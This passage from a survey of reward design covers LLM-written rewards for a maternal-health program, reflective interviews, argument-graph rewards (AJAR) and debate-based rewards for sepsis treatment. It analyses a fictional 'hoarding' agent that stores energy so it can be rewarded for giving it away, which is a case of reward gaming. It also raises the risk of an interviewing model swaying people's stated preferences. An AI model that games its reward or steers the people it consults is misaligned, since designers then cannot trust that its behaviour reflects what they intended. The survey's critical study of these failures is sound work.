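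None of these three works reports a test with health workers. Behari and colleagues wrote simulated planners' requests in English, and say that a real deployment would need field trials and work in Indian languages. More recent versions have mostly changed the technique. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trains a model for this translation instead of prompting a general one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a simulation based on ARMMAN's data, and *VORTEX* (2025) uses a simulated population of 800 mothers. ARMMAN has used restless bandits with real mothers, but the reward was fixed, so this is not evidence that planners can steer a bandit with typed requests.

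Code is the easiest of these forms to inspect for someone who can read it. It shows the features and their weights, and it always gives the same situation the same reward. A planner can change a number or rephrase the request. For people who don't read code, PRIORITY2REWARD also has charts comparing how calls and engagement would be spread across groups under the generated reward and the standard one.

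### Interviewing the person before building the reward

A judge or a code writer works from whatever the person happened to say. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) added a conversation meant to help people work out what they think before the model uses their views. They tried it on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to one agent. A blue agent moves around picking apples and garbage, and the participant wants it to behave "respectfully".

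The system groups a large pool of recorded clips by similarity and picks a typical clip from each group, so that the participant sees varied behaviour. For each clip, she says in one to three sentences whether the blue agent was respectful and why. The language model then guesses which features she is using, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it stole apples or cleared up garbage. She replies to both. If her view has changed, she can explain the first clips again.

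The system then looks for gaps in what it has learned. For each clip in a second pool, the model gives a probability p₁ that she would call the behaviour respectful and p₀ that she would call it disrespectful. The uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

U is 0.9 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The system asks her about the clip with the highest U and adds her explanation to the record. The finished reward model is a language model that receives the whole conversation and a new clip described in text characters. It gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is the more probable answer and 0 otherwise. Because it evaluates whole clips, it can reward a sequence that can't be recognized from any single moment, such as picking up garbage before apples.

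Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for this task, and more than half were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. Another nine used the system for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. The conversation took 16 minutes on average in the orchard study and 18 in the car study. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 new scenarios. The researchers used 20 of these to test the reward models and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison.

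| Method | Answers per person | Orchard study | Car study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 (orchard) or 6 (car), explained | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 4 (orchard) or 6 (car), explained | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each person | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everybody | 30 labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50% in either study. The orchard figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, because one kind was much more common. The numbers of explained examples come from the longer online version of the same paper.

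The dialogue did best where people disagreed most. Participants in the orchard study used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people used the same set. A single network trained on everybody's 630 labels did no better than chance. In the car study, people agreed more, and a simple network trained on 30 labels from one person beat the dialogue by 14 points. That network had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as 26 ready-made numbers, but even networks that worked from pictures scored 67% and 77%. A resident willing to label 30 evenings may therefore not need the interview, if the designer already knows which features matter.

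The same studies had appeared a year earlier in a preprint, Blair, Larson and Law's *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024). The participants and main results are identical, but some differences affect how to read the two versions. The preprint names GPT-4 Turbo as the model that guessed people's features, while the later paper names GPT-3.5 for the whole system. In the preprint, the comparison without dialogue uses only what people said before the reflection began, but in the later paper it also uses the clips chosen for uncertainty. If the preprint is right, some of the improvement may come from the extra clips and not from reflection. The preprint also claims in a caption that the dialogue consistently beat the other methods in the car study, but its own figures contradict this, and the later paper drops the claim.

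The researchers didn't train an agent on any of these reward models. In the preprint, they rely on Kwon and colleagues' finding that an agent's accuracy follows the accuracy of its reward. But the two are only loosely related, as the "versatile" style showed, and a reward model that is wrong about a third of the time gives an agent many errors to exploit.

The participant can inspect more than she could with a plain judge, because the model states its guess about her reasons in ordinary words, which she can reject, and she can reread the conversation. But the finished reward model is still a judge without a written rule, and each clip still requires a query. Blair and colleagues suggest having the model write code at the end instead, which would take less compute to run but be less flexible.

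### Gaps that the model fills by itself

The public-health work most clearly measures how often a model interprets an instruction differently from what its writers meant. One of the 16 instructions concerned "technically challenged" women, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. In one example, Gemini's first reward favoured women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or took their calls in the evening. On average, the researchers had used only 4% of the features Gemini chose for this instruction, and 6% after revision. For six of the 16 instructions, more than half of the features in the revised rewards were absent from the researchers' own rewards.

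Behari and colleagues note that the policies still did reasonably well on such instructions, perhaps because the wrong features overlapped with the right ones. But although a reward that favours illiterate women may reach many who share a phone, a woman who can read and shares her husband's phone would lose her call. The wording was also partly at fault, since Gemini's interpretation of "technically challenged" was plausible.

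Neither a better model nor more rounds of simulation would remove that ambiguity, because the simulated results contain no information about what the planner meant. Explanations help, since GPT-3 was less accurate without them. A question about the doubtful case should help more, but the system has to detect that the case is doubtful. If the model gives the neighbour's cold flat a 55% chance of being acceptable to the resident, U is 0.9 and the system asks about it. If the model gives the wrong reading a 95% chance, U is only 0.1 and the question may never come up. The designer should therefore write a few questions in advance about cases where plausible readings differ, however confident the model is.

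### Interviews that lead the speaker

An interviewer that offers suggestions can change the answer it is meant to record. From interviews afterwards, Blair and colleagues identify five of the 21 participants in the orchard study who reconsidered or revised their idea of respect because of the model's suggestions. They count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one, since people often form such preferences while answering questions about them. But a resident who wants every flat warm might also drop that demand because she was swayed by a program's fluent question about the cost to her neighbours.

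The studies can't separate these explanations, because they didn't compare people who received different suggestions. Participants also labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If the model had persuaded someone to care about garbage, her labels would reflect that, and a reward model that included the conversation would predict them better than one that didn't. Part of the nine-point improvement could therefore come from the model influencing people's views rather than understanding them. Blair and colleagues point out that the dialogue also helped in the car study, where people's views were more settled, but that result comes from nine people and is only borderline significant.

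A fairly easy test would be to have residents judge ten evenings before the interview and the same ten afterwards. During the interview, half the residents would hear a suggestion about cost and half a suggestion about health. If each group's answers move towards the suggestion it heard, the interview is influencing people's answers. The designer could then keep the first answers and ask residents about each one that changed.

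### Fluent rules that nobody checks

A reward can also look right but have a much weaker effect than the person asked for. For the instruction to favour the oldest mothers, the researchers' reward gave 2.1 points for an engaged woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other engaged woman. One of Gemini's rewards gave 1 and 0.6, and its revised version gave 1.2 and 1. A planner skimming the code would see that both of Gemini's rewards favour older women, but the revised version makes an older woman's engagement worth only 1.2 times as much as a younger woman's, compared with 21 times in the researchers' reward.

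Verma and colleagues measured another kind of hidden fault, side effects on people the request hadn't mentioned. Asking for priority for low-income women also reduced the benefit to highly educated women. The researchers compared two ways of preventing such side effects. One was to tell the model to avoid them. In the other, the model only wrote candidate rewards, and a separate program simulated each candidate, scored it on every part of the request and picked the winner by a fixed rule.

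| Who picks the reward | Gain for the groups named | Unintended shift between other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| Language model, told to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Separate program | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| Separate program that also scores side effects | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Telling the model to be careful hardly reduced the side effects and eliminated the gain. Measuring the side effects reduced them by about two thirds without leaving the women the request was meant to help worse off. But the program can only measure side effects that someone has thought to list, and its rule for weighing one group against another is fixed, when the planner should choose it.

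It is still unknown whether health workers would notice a bad reward by looking at PRIORITY2REWARD's charts, although participants in Rani and colleagues' study could usually match a reward to the right video. Charts of averages can hide the cases that matter. If only one household in twenty turns its heating down because it fears the bill, the two heating rules could produce almost the same average temperature, and the resident would need to see that one flat to tell the rules apart.

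## Using a graph of arguments as the reward function

A resident has no written rule to check when a language model supplies the verdicts, and she may not be able to read a rule written as reward code. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule that is meant to be both explicit and readable. Experts write short arguments for and against calling an action good, and record which arguments defeat which others. After each action, a program works out which arguments survive and calculates a reward from them. Chaput, a member of the group, explains the method in his thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

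### Arguments, attacks and defence

AJAR builds on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. In this theory, an *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a record of which arguments *attack* which others. People usually draw it as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

Chaput gives an example with three arguments, slightly reworded here:

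- **A:** The building did not consume too much.
- **B:** The building consumed more than the average. (This attacks A.)
- **C:** The building had been short of electricity for several hours. (This attacks B.)

C *defends* A because it attacks B, A's only attacker. To find which arguments survive, we accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeat with the rest. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and reject B. A then has no remaining attacker, so we accept it too.

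The surviving set, {A, C}, is the *grounded extension*, the smallest set of arguments that includes every argument it defends and contains no two that conflict. The empty set doesn't qualify because it leaves out C, which needs no defence, and {C} doesn't qualify because it defends A but doesn't include A.

Two arguments can also attack each other, such as "the building had to buy from the national grid" and "the building could have waited an hour". If no other argument attacks either one, each is defended only by itself, so the grounded extension leaves out both. If a third argument, "the battery was empty", attacks "could have waited", then "had to buy" is accepted.

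Other definitions would return two sets for the tie, one with each argument, and the program would have to choose between them. Chaput uses the grounded extension because every framework has exactly one and a program can find it quickly, in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. However, an expert's argument can be true and still be ignored because it is tied with another. Alcaraz (2026) warns in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that the grounded extension may lead to undesired behaviour when a graph contains mutual attacks or longer loops.

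### From a situation to a reward

AJAR has one *judge* for each value. A judge is a program, not a person, and the simulated neighbourhood, with its four values, has four. Each has its own graph. Every argument in the graph has a condition that determines when it is true, and a label: *pro* if it supports calling the action moral, *con* if it supports calling it immoral, and *neutral* if it only serves to defeat other arguments. Every hour, each judge does the following for each building:

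1. It receives the situation, which includes what every building observed and did, and some figures worked out in advance, such as average comfort.
2. It checks each argument's condition and removes the arguments that are false, along with their attacks.
3. It finds the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
4. It counts the surviving pros and cons and turns the counts into a number.

The program then combines the judges' numbers into one reward for the building's agent.

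Suppose that in the three-argument example A is a pro, B is a con and C is neutral. A flat uses 27% more than the average after several hours of shortage. All three arguments hold, A and C survive, and the flat gets a high reward. A week later it uses the same amount with no shortage beforehand. The judge removes C, so B survives and defeats A, and the flat gets a low reward. A mathematical formula could contain the same exception, but in the graph it is a separate, named item that a resident can point to and ask why it is there.

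Because each value has its own graph, designers can add or remove a value without rethinking the others. However, an argument about comfort can't attack one about sustainability. If a resident thinks it's fine to buy from the national grid when a flat is freezing, somebody has to add "the flat was freezing" to the sustainability graph as a neutral argument. Alcaraz lists this separation as a weakness of AJAR because it ignores how values might conflict.

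In the same chapter, Chaput presents another method, LAJIMA, that uses logical rules instead of a graph. One rule, for example, makes it moral to buy up to 100 W from the national grid and immoral to buy more. Each judge uses its rules to label each of the six parts of an agent's action moral, immoral or neutral. The number it gives is the share of moral labels among those that aren't neutral, or 0.5 if all are neutral. A judge with one moral, two immoral and three neutral labels therefore gives 1/3.

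LAJIMA's judges have access only to what the agent observed, whereas AJAR's judges have data from every building. This lets AJAR compare a flat with the average, but a central program has to collect data on every household's comfort and consumption. Neighbours can't see each other's data, but Chaput expects some people won't want to share theirs at all.

### Turning the surviving arguments into a number

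The last step of the judging looks like a technical detail, but it determines how much each argument matters. Let p and c be the numbers of pros and cons that survive, and P and C the numbers of pros and cons in the whole graph, including inactive ones. Chaput compares several formulas, among them these four:

- **Simple:** p / (p + c), or 0.5 if no pro or con survives
- **Diff:** p/P − c/C
- **Grad:** 0.5 + 0.5 × p/P − 0.5 × c/C
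- **Offset:** (1 + p) / (1 + c), but never more than 1

The reward called Simple is the share of pros among the pros and cons that survive. Chaput notes that three or four pros with no cons both earn 1, so an agent that already has three pros and no cons gets no extra reward for improving further.

Grad and diff avoid this by comparing the survivors with everything in the graph. They have the opposite problem when two pros can't both be true, because the maximum score is then impossible to reach. The two formulas are the same measure on different scales, since diff always equals 2 × grad − 1.

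Offset can only lower the reward from its maximum of 1. An action earns 1 whenever it has at least as many pros as cons, including when no arguments apply to it. An expert who adds many pros to the graph may therefore stop the cons from affecting the reward without realising it.

Another formula, ratio, compares the number of survivors with the largest number that have survived together so far. The same behaviour can therefore receive a lower reward later in training if the maximum has risen since.

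All these formulas give equal weight to arguments of the same kind. If "the flat used slightly more than average" and "the building with medical equipment lost power" are both cons in one graph, they reduce the reward equally. Splitting an argument also gives it more weight, much as splitting an objective did in the household's list. Suppose the expert has two pros and replaces one of them, "the flat was warm", with "the bedroom was warm" and "the living room was warm". Under grad, warmth now accounts for two thirds of the possible praise, up from half.

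Counting also makes the reward coarse. In Chaput's example, an action is moral if the agent consumed no more than 10% above the average. An agent that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets the same reward as before, so it has no signal to keep cutting. Experts can add more thresholds, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, but a cut from 27% to 21% still doesn't change the reward. The extra thresholds also make the graph harder to read, because an exception for buildings that had been short of electricity now has to attack each of the three arguments.

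A mathematical formula reflects every small improvement. However, the chapter's formula for comparison is consumption minus 1.1 times the average, which rises as the agent consumes more. An engineer who used it as a reward without reversing the sign would encourage agents to waste electricity. Arguments make this mistake less likely, since few people would label "the building used too much" a pro.

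For graphs, Chaput suggests that giving arguments different weights might reduce the coarseness. In slides from March 2023, Chaput asks whether argumentation can express every moral value and answers "Probably not".

### Correcting an agent that hoards

Chaput illustrates the benefit of explicit attacks with the hoarding agent, which stores energy so that it can be rewarded for giving it away an hour later. The rewards alone might run 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, which looks odd but doesn't show what is wrong. The record of active arguments would show "stored too much" in the low hours and "gave a lot" in the high ones. This is an advantage over a reward that is only a number, but the record still has to be checked. A program would have to search it for such patterns, because four judges and 26 buildings produce about 911,000 judgements in a simulated year.

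Once the expert has spotted the problem, she can add an argument, "the building stored a lot an hour ago", that attacks "the building gave energy". Chaput says this will stop the agent from receiving a high reward, but whether it does depends on the reward formula.

Suppose the inclusiveness graph has two pros, "the building gave energy" and "its comfort was close to the median", and one con, "the building took energy from a neighbour in need". In the hour when the hoarding agent gives its energy away, both pros hold and the con doesn't. The expert then adds her correction as a neutral argument, which defeats one of the pros. She could instead label it a con, so that it also counts against the agent.

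| Formula | Before the correction | Correction is neutral | Correction is a con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Offset | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diff | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under simple and offset, the neutral correction changes the graph but not the reward. The agent still receives the maximum reward, so it has no reason to stop. If "gave energy" had been the only surviving pro, the reward would have fallen from 1 to 0.5 under simple but would still have been 1 under offset.

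The average reward over both hours shows whether hoarding is still worthwhile. Suppose a building has no surplus of its own and its comfort stays close to the median. Under grad, it earns 0.75 every hour if it never gives. If it alternates between hoarding and giving, it earns 0.75 and then 1, an average of 0.875, so hoarding raises its reward. With the neutral correction, alternating earns 0.75 in both hours, so hoarding gains it nothing. With the correction as a con, alternating averages 0.625, so hoarding lowers its reward. Under simple, the building earns 1 every hour whether it hoards or never gives, both before the correction and with the neutral one.

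However, labelling the correction as a con also weakens the existing con. Under grad, the penalty was 0.5 when the graph had only one con, but with two cons, each carries a penalty of 0.25. By penalising hoarding, the expert has halved the penalty for taking energy from a neighbour in need, without changing that argument.

The expert is unlikely to notice any of this because she doesn't see the formula. According to the software's documentation, ethicsai's *Argumentation-based reward functions*, the programmer builds the graph first and chooses the formula later, when creating the judge. The documentation's example uses the formula called "simple". The software could show the old and new rewards for a few typical hours whenever somebody edits the graph, so that the expert would see that her correction had changed nothing.

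The correction also needs a record of past actions. In the version that Chaput describes, the situation includes the current state and the agents' latest actions, and he mentions a longer record as a possible extension. An engineer would have to add that record before any argument about the previous hour could work. Even then, the learning agent would observe how full its battery is but not when the battery was filled, so two hours that look identical to the agent could earn different rewards.

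Chaput calls the hoarding case fictional. He did not run a simulation in which agents learned to hoard and then stopped after a correction.

### What the simulations measured

Chaput did test whether agents can learn from rewards of this kind, using the simulated neighbourhood of 26 buildings and a larger one with 80 households, 20 offices and a school. In some scenarios, all four judges were active throughout. In others, only the affordability judge was active at first, and the rest joined after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. In still others, the judges dropped out in a similar sequence. Chaput meant these changes to imitate a society whose moral views shift over time.

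He ran each scenario ten times, and the agents scored above 0.9 with every formula in every scenario. He had not retuned the learning algorithms for the new rewards, so careful tuning can't explain the result. The high scores also ease the worry about coarseness somewhat, since the counts evidently gave the agents enough information to learn from.

But the score is the average reward the agents were earning at the end. It measures how well they learned to satisfy the graphs, and would be just as high if the graphs were wrong. Agents that hoard would score well under a graph with no argument about hoarding. To find out whether the graphs capture what people mean, somebody has to judge the behaviour by another standard, such as the residents' own opinion of a simulated week. Chaput presents the experiments as a proof of concept.

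The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of learning. The results include no agents that act at random, so it is unclear how far above chance a score of 0.9 is. Under offset, an agent to which no argument applies scores 1 without having learned anything.

Comparisons between the formulas have a similar problem. Chaput reports slightly higher rewards for offset, grad and simple, but these don't mean that the agents behaved any better, because the formulas differ in scale. Identical behaviour that scores 0.95 under grad scores 0.9 under diff.

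The same caution applies to LAJIMA. Its agents scored nearly 1 when the only judge was affordability or security of supply, but about 0.5 when it was inclusiveness. The experiments scored each method's agents with that method's own rewards. The results may be a sign that AJAR's rewards give agents more detailed guidance, as Chaput thinks, but AJAR may just give higher scores for the same behaviour.

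### Whether non-experts can read the graph

*Machine Ethics and Normative Systems* (Chaput, 2023), a set of slides from February 2023, lists easier communication with regulators, domain experts and users among AJAR's advantages. Chaput is more cautious in the thesis, where he recalls that doctors found it hard to understand Mycin, an early medical system based on logical rules, and to add their own knowledge to it. He suggests that a graph may be easier for lay people than rules written as text, but says he did not test this with users.

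Psychological experiments on argument graphs in general provide some evidence. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports an experiment with 98 students of special education in Belgrade who knew nothing about computer science or argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, the students rated the strength of arguments in 16 small disputes. Fifty-seven saw the text with a graph, and 41 saw only the text.

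The researchers checked whether the ratings followed principles from argumentation theory. One principle requires people to rate arguments by the pattern of attacks, not their content. For example, in one dispute, two historians disagree about who a painter's only wife was, and both contradict a man who claims the painter had several. In another, two detectives disagree about a murder weapon, and both contradict the suspect's son. The pattern is the same, so the historians' arguments should get the same ratings as the detectives'. Across five such pairs of disputes, 49% to 74% of the students with a graph gave matching ratings, compared with 7% to 49% of those without one.

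This shows that the graph helped people to see the structure of a dispute. It's less clear that a designer wants this from residents. Under the principle, people must disregard what the arguments are about, and a resident who ranks a power cut in the building with medical equipment far above a slightly high bill would break it for a good reason. AJAR's formulas don't take the content into account either, so a graph could make people more comfortable with a count they ought to question.

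A later study, the second in *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, partly confirmed the earlier findings, but showing a graph did not help people with new principles. These included *simple reinstatement*, in which one argument defends another by attacking its attacker, as C does for A. Every exception in AJAR that rescues a pro relies on this pattern. A brief tutorial improved performance on several principles, and people who saw no graph did better if they drew one themselves. Designers could therefore start by teaching residents how defence works and letting them draw a small graph.

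People can also disagree with the grounded extension itself. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 undergraduates to imagine searching for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In each argument, one islander said where the treasure was, and often that another islander couldn't be trusted. The students saw the arguments as text and as a graph, discussed them in small groups, and then individually marked each one accepted, rejected or undecided.

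The students' answers matched the grounded extension 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But the grounded extension left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so always answering "undecided" would have matched it 80% of the time. Twelve students often gave inconsistent answers, such as accepting both an argument and its attacker. Of the other 49, 22 never gave a consistent answer that differed from the grounded extension, and many of them may just have chosen "undecided" whenever they were unsure. The remaining 27 gave answers closer to a rival definition that treats loops of attacks differently. It matched 80% of their answers, compared with 73% for the grounded extension.

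Cramer and Guillaume chose these graphs to make the definitions disagree, so they were harder than a typical household graph needs to be. In a graph without loops, the standard definitions all give the same result. Experts who write a reward should therefore avoid loops where they can, and the software should warn them about any that remain. Otherwise a resident may think an argument has won when the judge has dropped it as part of a tie.

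### Whether non-experts can edit it

Writing a graph is harder than reading one, because the writer has to decide which arguments attack which. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), participants read dialogues and recorded how the statements were connected. They had no major problems recognising which statements were related, but some had trouble marking the type of connection. The graphs that differed most from what the researchers intended were all missing at least one of the same three attacks. In a reward function, one missing attack can cancel an exception. If the expert forgets the arrow from "had been short of electricity" to "consumed more than the average", the flat loses its reward after a shortage, even though both arguments are in the graph.

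*Argumentation Reward Designer* is a tool that makes AJAR graphs easier to draw. The user places arguments on a grid, draws arrows between them, and exports the graph as a picture or code. The tool should suit a workshop with residents, who could discuss the picture without seeing any code. It seems to have no published user tests.

After drawing the graph, the writer still has to write the conditions. In the ethicsai documentation, each condition is a short piece of Python, a programming language. The argument "the agent has a comfort greater than 90%" becomes `s['comfort'] > 0.9`. A resident could learn to read this line, but the number in it depends on how the engineers measure comfort. For "The flat was cold", someone still has to decide what temperature counts as cold, as they did with a language model. Everyone can see the sentence in the graph, but the decision about its meaning can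 stay hidden in the code. To prevent this, the designers could print the threshold beside each argument and show residents a few evenings that fall on either side of it.

People can also enter arguments in tables instead of graphs. *Web-Gorgias-B* (Spanoudakis, Kostis and Mania, 2021) presents a web tool that lets people with little or no knowledge of argumentation do this, and name a default option for a given scenario. Web developers, students and argumentation experts evaluated the tool, and most of them were probably more used to formal notation than a typical tenant. The tool produces policies for making decisions, not rewards for a learning system.

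### Work since the thesis

Alcaraz, who worked on AJAR as an intern, built a new system on it in his doctoral thesis, which he presented in March 2026. He criticises AJAR's way of combining the judges' numbers as largely arbitrary. He also objects that AJAR turns moral judgements into rewards that an agent can trade against success at its main task, which he thinks is acceptable for ethical values but not for norms that people must obey. The building that must never lose power presents the same difficulty.

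Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, puts compliance with norms ahead of the agent's ordinary reward. Arguments determine whether a norm applies in a given situation. They can come from several stakeholders who disagree, but these stakeholders are computer models of what a user, a manufacturer or the police might argue. Another program, ARIA, extracts arguments from data about past behaviour, so designers don't have to write every exception by hand, but this also moves the method away from asking people. Alcaraz evaluated the parts of the system on a simulated taxi, standard datasets and small artificial decision problems.

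Chaput is returning to the question of non-experts in a project funded for 2026 and 2027. The slides for *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) describe a simulated garden in which agents try to earn money, limit pollution and keep a variety of flowers. These aims conflict, because a rose sells for five times as much as a daisy but does nothing about pollution until it is fully grown. Chaput calls AJAR's counting formulas ad hoc in the slides. The first stage of the project, an internship in 2026, is meant to replace them with a method that gives arguments degrees of strength, and to develop a procedure for building the graph from a stated value. The values will come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, whose published definitions take the place of a human expert. As of January 2026, the garden had no argument-based rewards yet,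 and the agents were learning from ordinary formulas.

A second internship, in 2027, is supposed to develop explanations in dialogue form and design an experiment on whether non-specialists understand AJAR's judgements. The experiment would be the first direct test of the claim that non-specialists can follow such a reward. Understanding a judgement is easier than correcting one, so it would be more useful to include an editing task as well. Participants could watch an agent hoard, change the graph to stop it, and see whether the agent's reward falls.

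## Using arguments to interpret and extend people's judgements

Writing or editing a graph of arguments is a lot to ask of a resident. In a second group of methods, people only give judgements, usually by comparing two options, and arguments help the designer learn more from each judgement. Some methods apply one answer to many similar cases. Others use software to present the evidence for a decision before people judge it.

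### Spreading one answer over many cases

Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, treat whole behaviours as arguments. Their agent moves around a square maze, one unit wide, looking for a green goal. Each recorded run of 20 steps counts as an argument for behaving that way. The method has six steps:

1. The untrained agent produces 100 runs from random starting points.
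2. A program compares every two runs step by step. If they are ever more than 0.2 units apart, they attack each other, on the theory that they disagree about what to do. This gave 4,115 conflicting pairs out of a possible 4,950.
3. A person watches videos of some conflicting pairs and picks the better run in each.
4. The program extends these answers to all the conflicting pairs.
5. A neural network learns a reward that explains the full set of preferences, using the Bradley-Terry model.
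6. The agent learns from that reward with a form of Q-learning.

The fourth step uses the argumentation theory. The grounded extension is empty when every argument has an attacker, as is almost certain here. Ward and colleagues therefore use *preferred extensions*, which are sets that contain no conflict, defend all their members, and can't be enlarged without losing one of these properties. The term doesn't refer to people's preferences. A graph can have many preferred extensions. Because all the attacks here go both ways, each extension is a group of runs that are all close to one another, with no other run close enough to all of them to join.

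The program ranks these groups by counting the person's answers. Group 1 ranks above group 2 if the person preferred a run from group 1 to one from group 2 more often than the reverse. A run can belong to several groups, so the program compares two runs by their highest-ranked groups. It then deletes the lower-ranked run's attack on the higher-ranked one and keeps the reverse attack. The remaining attacks are the preferences that the network learns from.

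Suppose the resident has 40 recorded evenings, 20 that stayed near 21°C and 20 that fell to about 17°C. If evenings conflict whenever their temperatures differ by more than 1°C at any hour, the program finds two groups. She compares one warm evening with one cool one and picks the warm one. The program then ranks the warm group first and infers that each of the 20 warm evenings beats each of the 20 cool ones, so her one answer yields 400 pairwise preferences.

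The experiments used both real and simulated feedback. The real feedback consisted of 200 answers, apparently from one person, referred to as "the human". The simulated preferences came from a reward that the researchers had spent about ten hours designing and tuning.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy, with arguments | Distance to goal, standard method | Distance to goal, with arguments |
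|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 100 answers | 79.8% | 84.7% | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Person, 200 answers | 89.6% | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Simulated, 4,115 pairs | 89.5% | 95.4% | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is the share of test preferences that the reward model predicted correctly. The distances are averages over three agents, each trained for 15 minutes. With 100 answers, the standard method produced an agent that just moved downwards, while the same answers extended by arguments produced a much better one. With 200 answers the gain in accuracy disappeared, although the agent still got closer to the goal. (A smaller distance isn't always better, because the agent may have to move away from the goal to get round a wall.)

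The rise in accuracy in the simulation is odd, because the standard model already had the correct preference for all 4,115 pairs. Extending preferences from groups could only replace some correct ones with wrong ones. Ward and colleagues don't explain the rise. Perhaps preferences between groups form a simpler pattern, which a small network learns more easily.

The groups may also reflect where the runs started rather than how the agent behaved. The agent moves less than 0.4 units in 20 steps, so whether two runs conflict depends heavily on their starting points. The person's answers may mostly have taught the network which parts of the maze are good. That is useful in a maze with a fixed goal, but it would help less in a task where the starting point is a poor guide to the quality of a decision. The researchers also did not compare their method with an ordinary clustering program that groups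 similar runs without using arguments.

In a further test, the agent produced new runs after each round of learning, and the researchers collected new preferences on them. Ward and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a person supplied these preferences. Using arguments gave a worse result than the standard method, with a final distance of 0.97 compared with 0.76. Ward and colleagues call this surprising. One plausible cause is that the runs in each round all started from the same place, so many were too similar to conflict and the program ignored the differences between them.

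### When an inferred preference is wrong

If the resident had tapped the wrong evening, the cool group would have come first and all 400 inferred preferences would have been wrong. Basing the ranking on more answers reduces this risk. If 15% of her answers are slips, a ranking based on one answer is wrong 15% of the time, but one based on the majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time. In the maze, 100 answers supported 4,115 preferences, or about 41 preferences per answer.

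A wrong answer is easy to correct once somebody finds it. The designer changes the answer, the program counts again, and the 400 preferences reverse, although the network then needs retraining. Ward and colleagues present this ability to withdraw conclusions as a main reason for using argumentation, but they didn't test it by deliberately entering a wrong answer.

An inferred preference can also be wrong even if the resident answered every question correctly. Suppose she was away on one of the 20 cool evenings and was glad that the heating stayed off. The program still infers that this evening was worse than all 20 warm ones, because it compares evenings only by temperature. It also shows her only conflicting pairs, so she will never see that evening beside another cool one, the comparison that would reveal the mistake. To avoid this mistake, the designer would have to include whether anybody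 was at home in the measure of similarity. The rule for similarity is therefore part of the reward specification, and residents should be able to question it.

### A debate about each treatment

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) uses arguments to train an agent whose decisions people can check from a few facts. The agent treats sepsis, in which a severe infection damages the organs. Every four hours, it chooses one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The data come from the records of 18,585 patients, each described by 44 features such as heart rate, blood acidity and age.

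A baseline agent first learns from an ordinary reward, which gives 15 if the patient survives, −15 if the patient dies, and smaller amounts for changes in health along the way. A second agent then learns from a mixture of this reward and the result of a debate:

r = (1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × debate reward

The debate compares the second agent's treatment with the baseline's. Two programs, one for each treatment, take turns presenting one of the patient's 44 features as evidence until each has presented three. A judge model sees only those six feature values and the two treatments, and scores how well the evidence supports each treatment. The debate reward is 5 if the second agent's treatment scores higher, −5 if the baseline's does, and 0 if the two agents chose the same treatment.

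The judge is a neural network that learned from preferences, again with the Bradley-Terry model. But no clinician compared any treatments for this purpose. Sukovic and Radanovic paired each treatment in the records with a random alternative and assumed that a human judge would always prefer the recorded one. They then measured how often the judge model picked the recorded treatment:

| Who chose the six features | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy when an opponent chose three of them |
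|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 65% | Not tested |
| SHAP, a standard method for finding which inputs influenced a model | about 70% | Not tested |
| Program trained alone to convince the judge | nearly 90% | 38% |
| Programs trained by debating | nearly 90% | about 85% |

In the middle column, the programs presented evidence for the treatment that the clinician had given, so the 90% shows that the judge can recognise that treatment when a program selects facts in its favour. The last column is a harder test because a trained opponent argued for the alternative. The opponent won 62% of the time against the program that had never faced opposition. Programs that had trained by debating chose facts that were much harder to rebut.

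Sukovic and Radanovic also used the records to estimate how well patients would have done under the learned policies, none of which was used to treat anyone. Adding the debate reward hardly worsened these estimates, and the agent trained on debates alone remained competitive. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of decisions on which the two agents agreed fell from 49% to 35%, and the judge increasingly favoured the second agent when they disagreed. Showing the judge all 44 features instead of six led to policies that matched the recorded treatments about as often, which suggests that six well-chosen facts contain most of the information the judge needs. However, the estimated outcomes were somewhat better with all 44 features at high values of λ.

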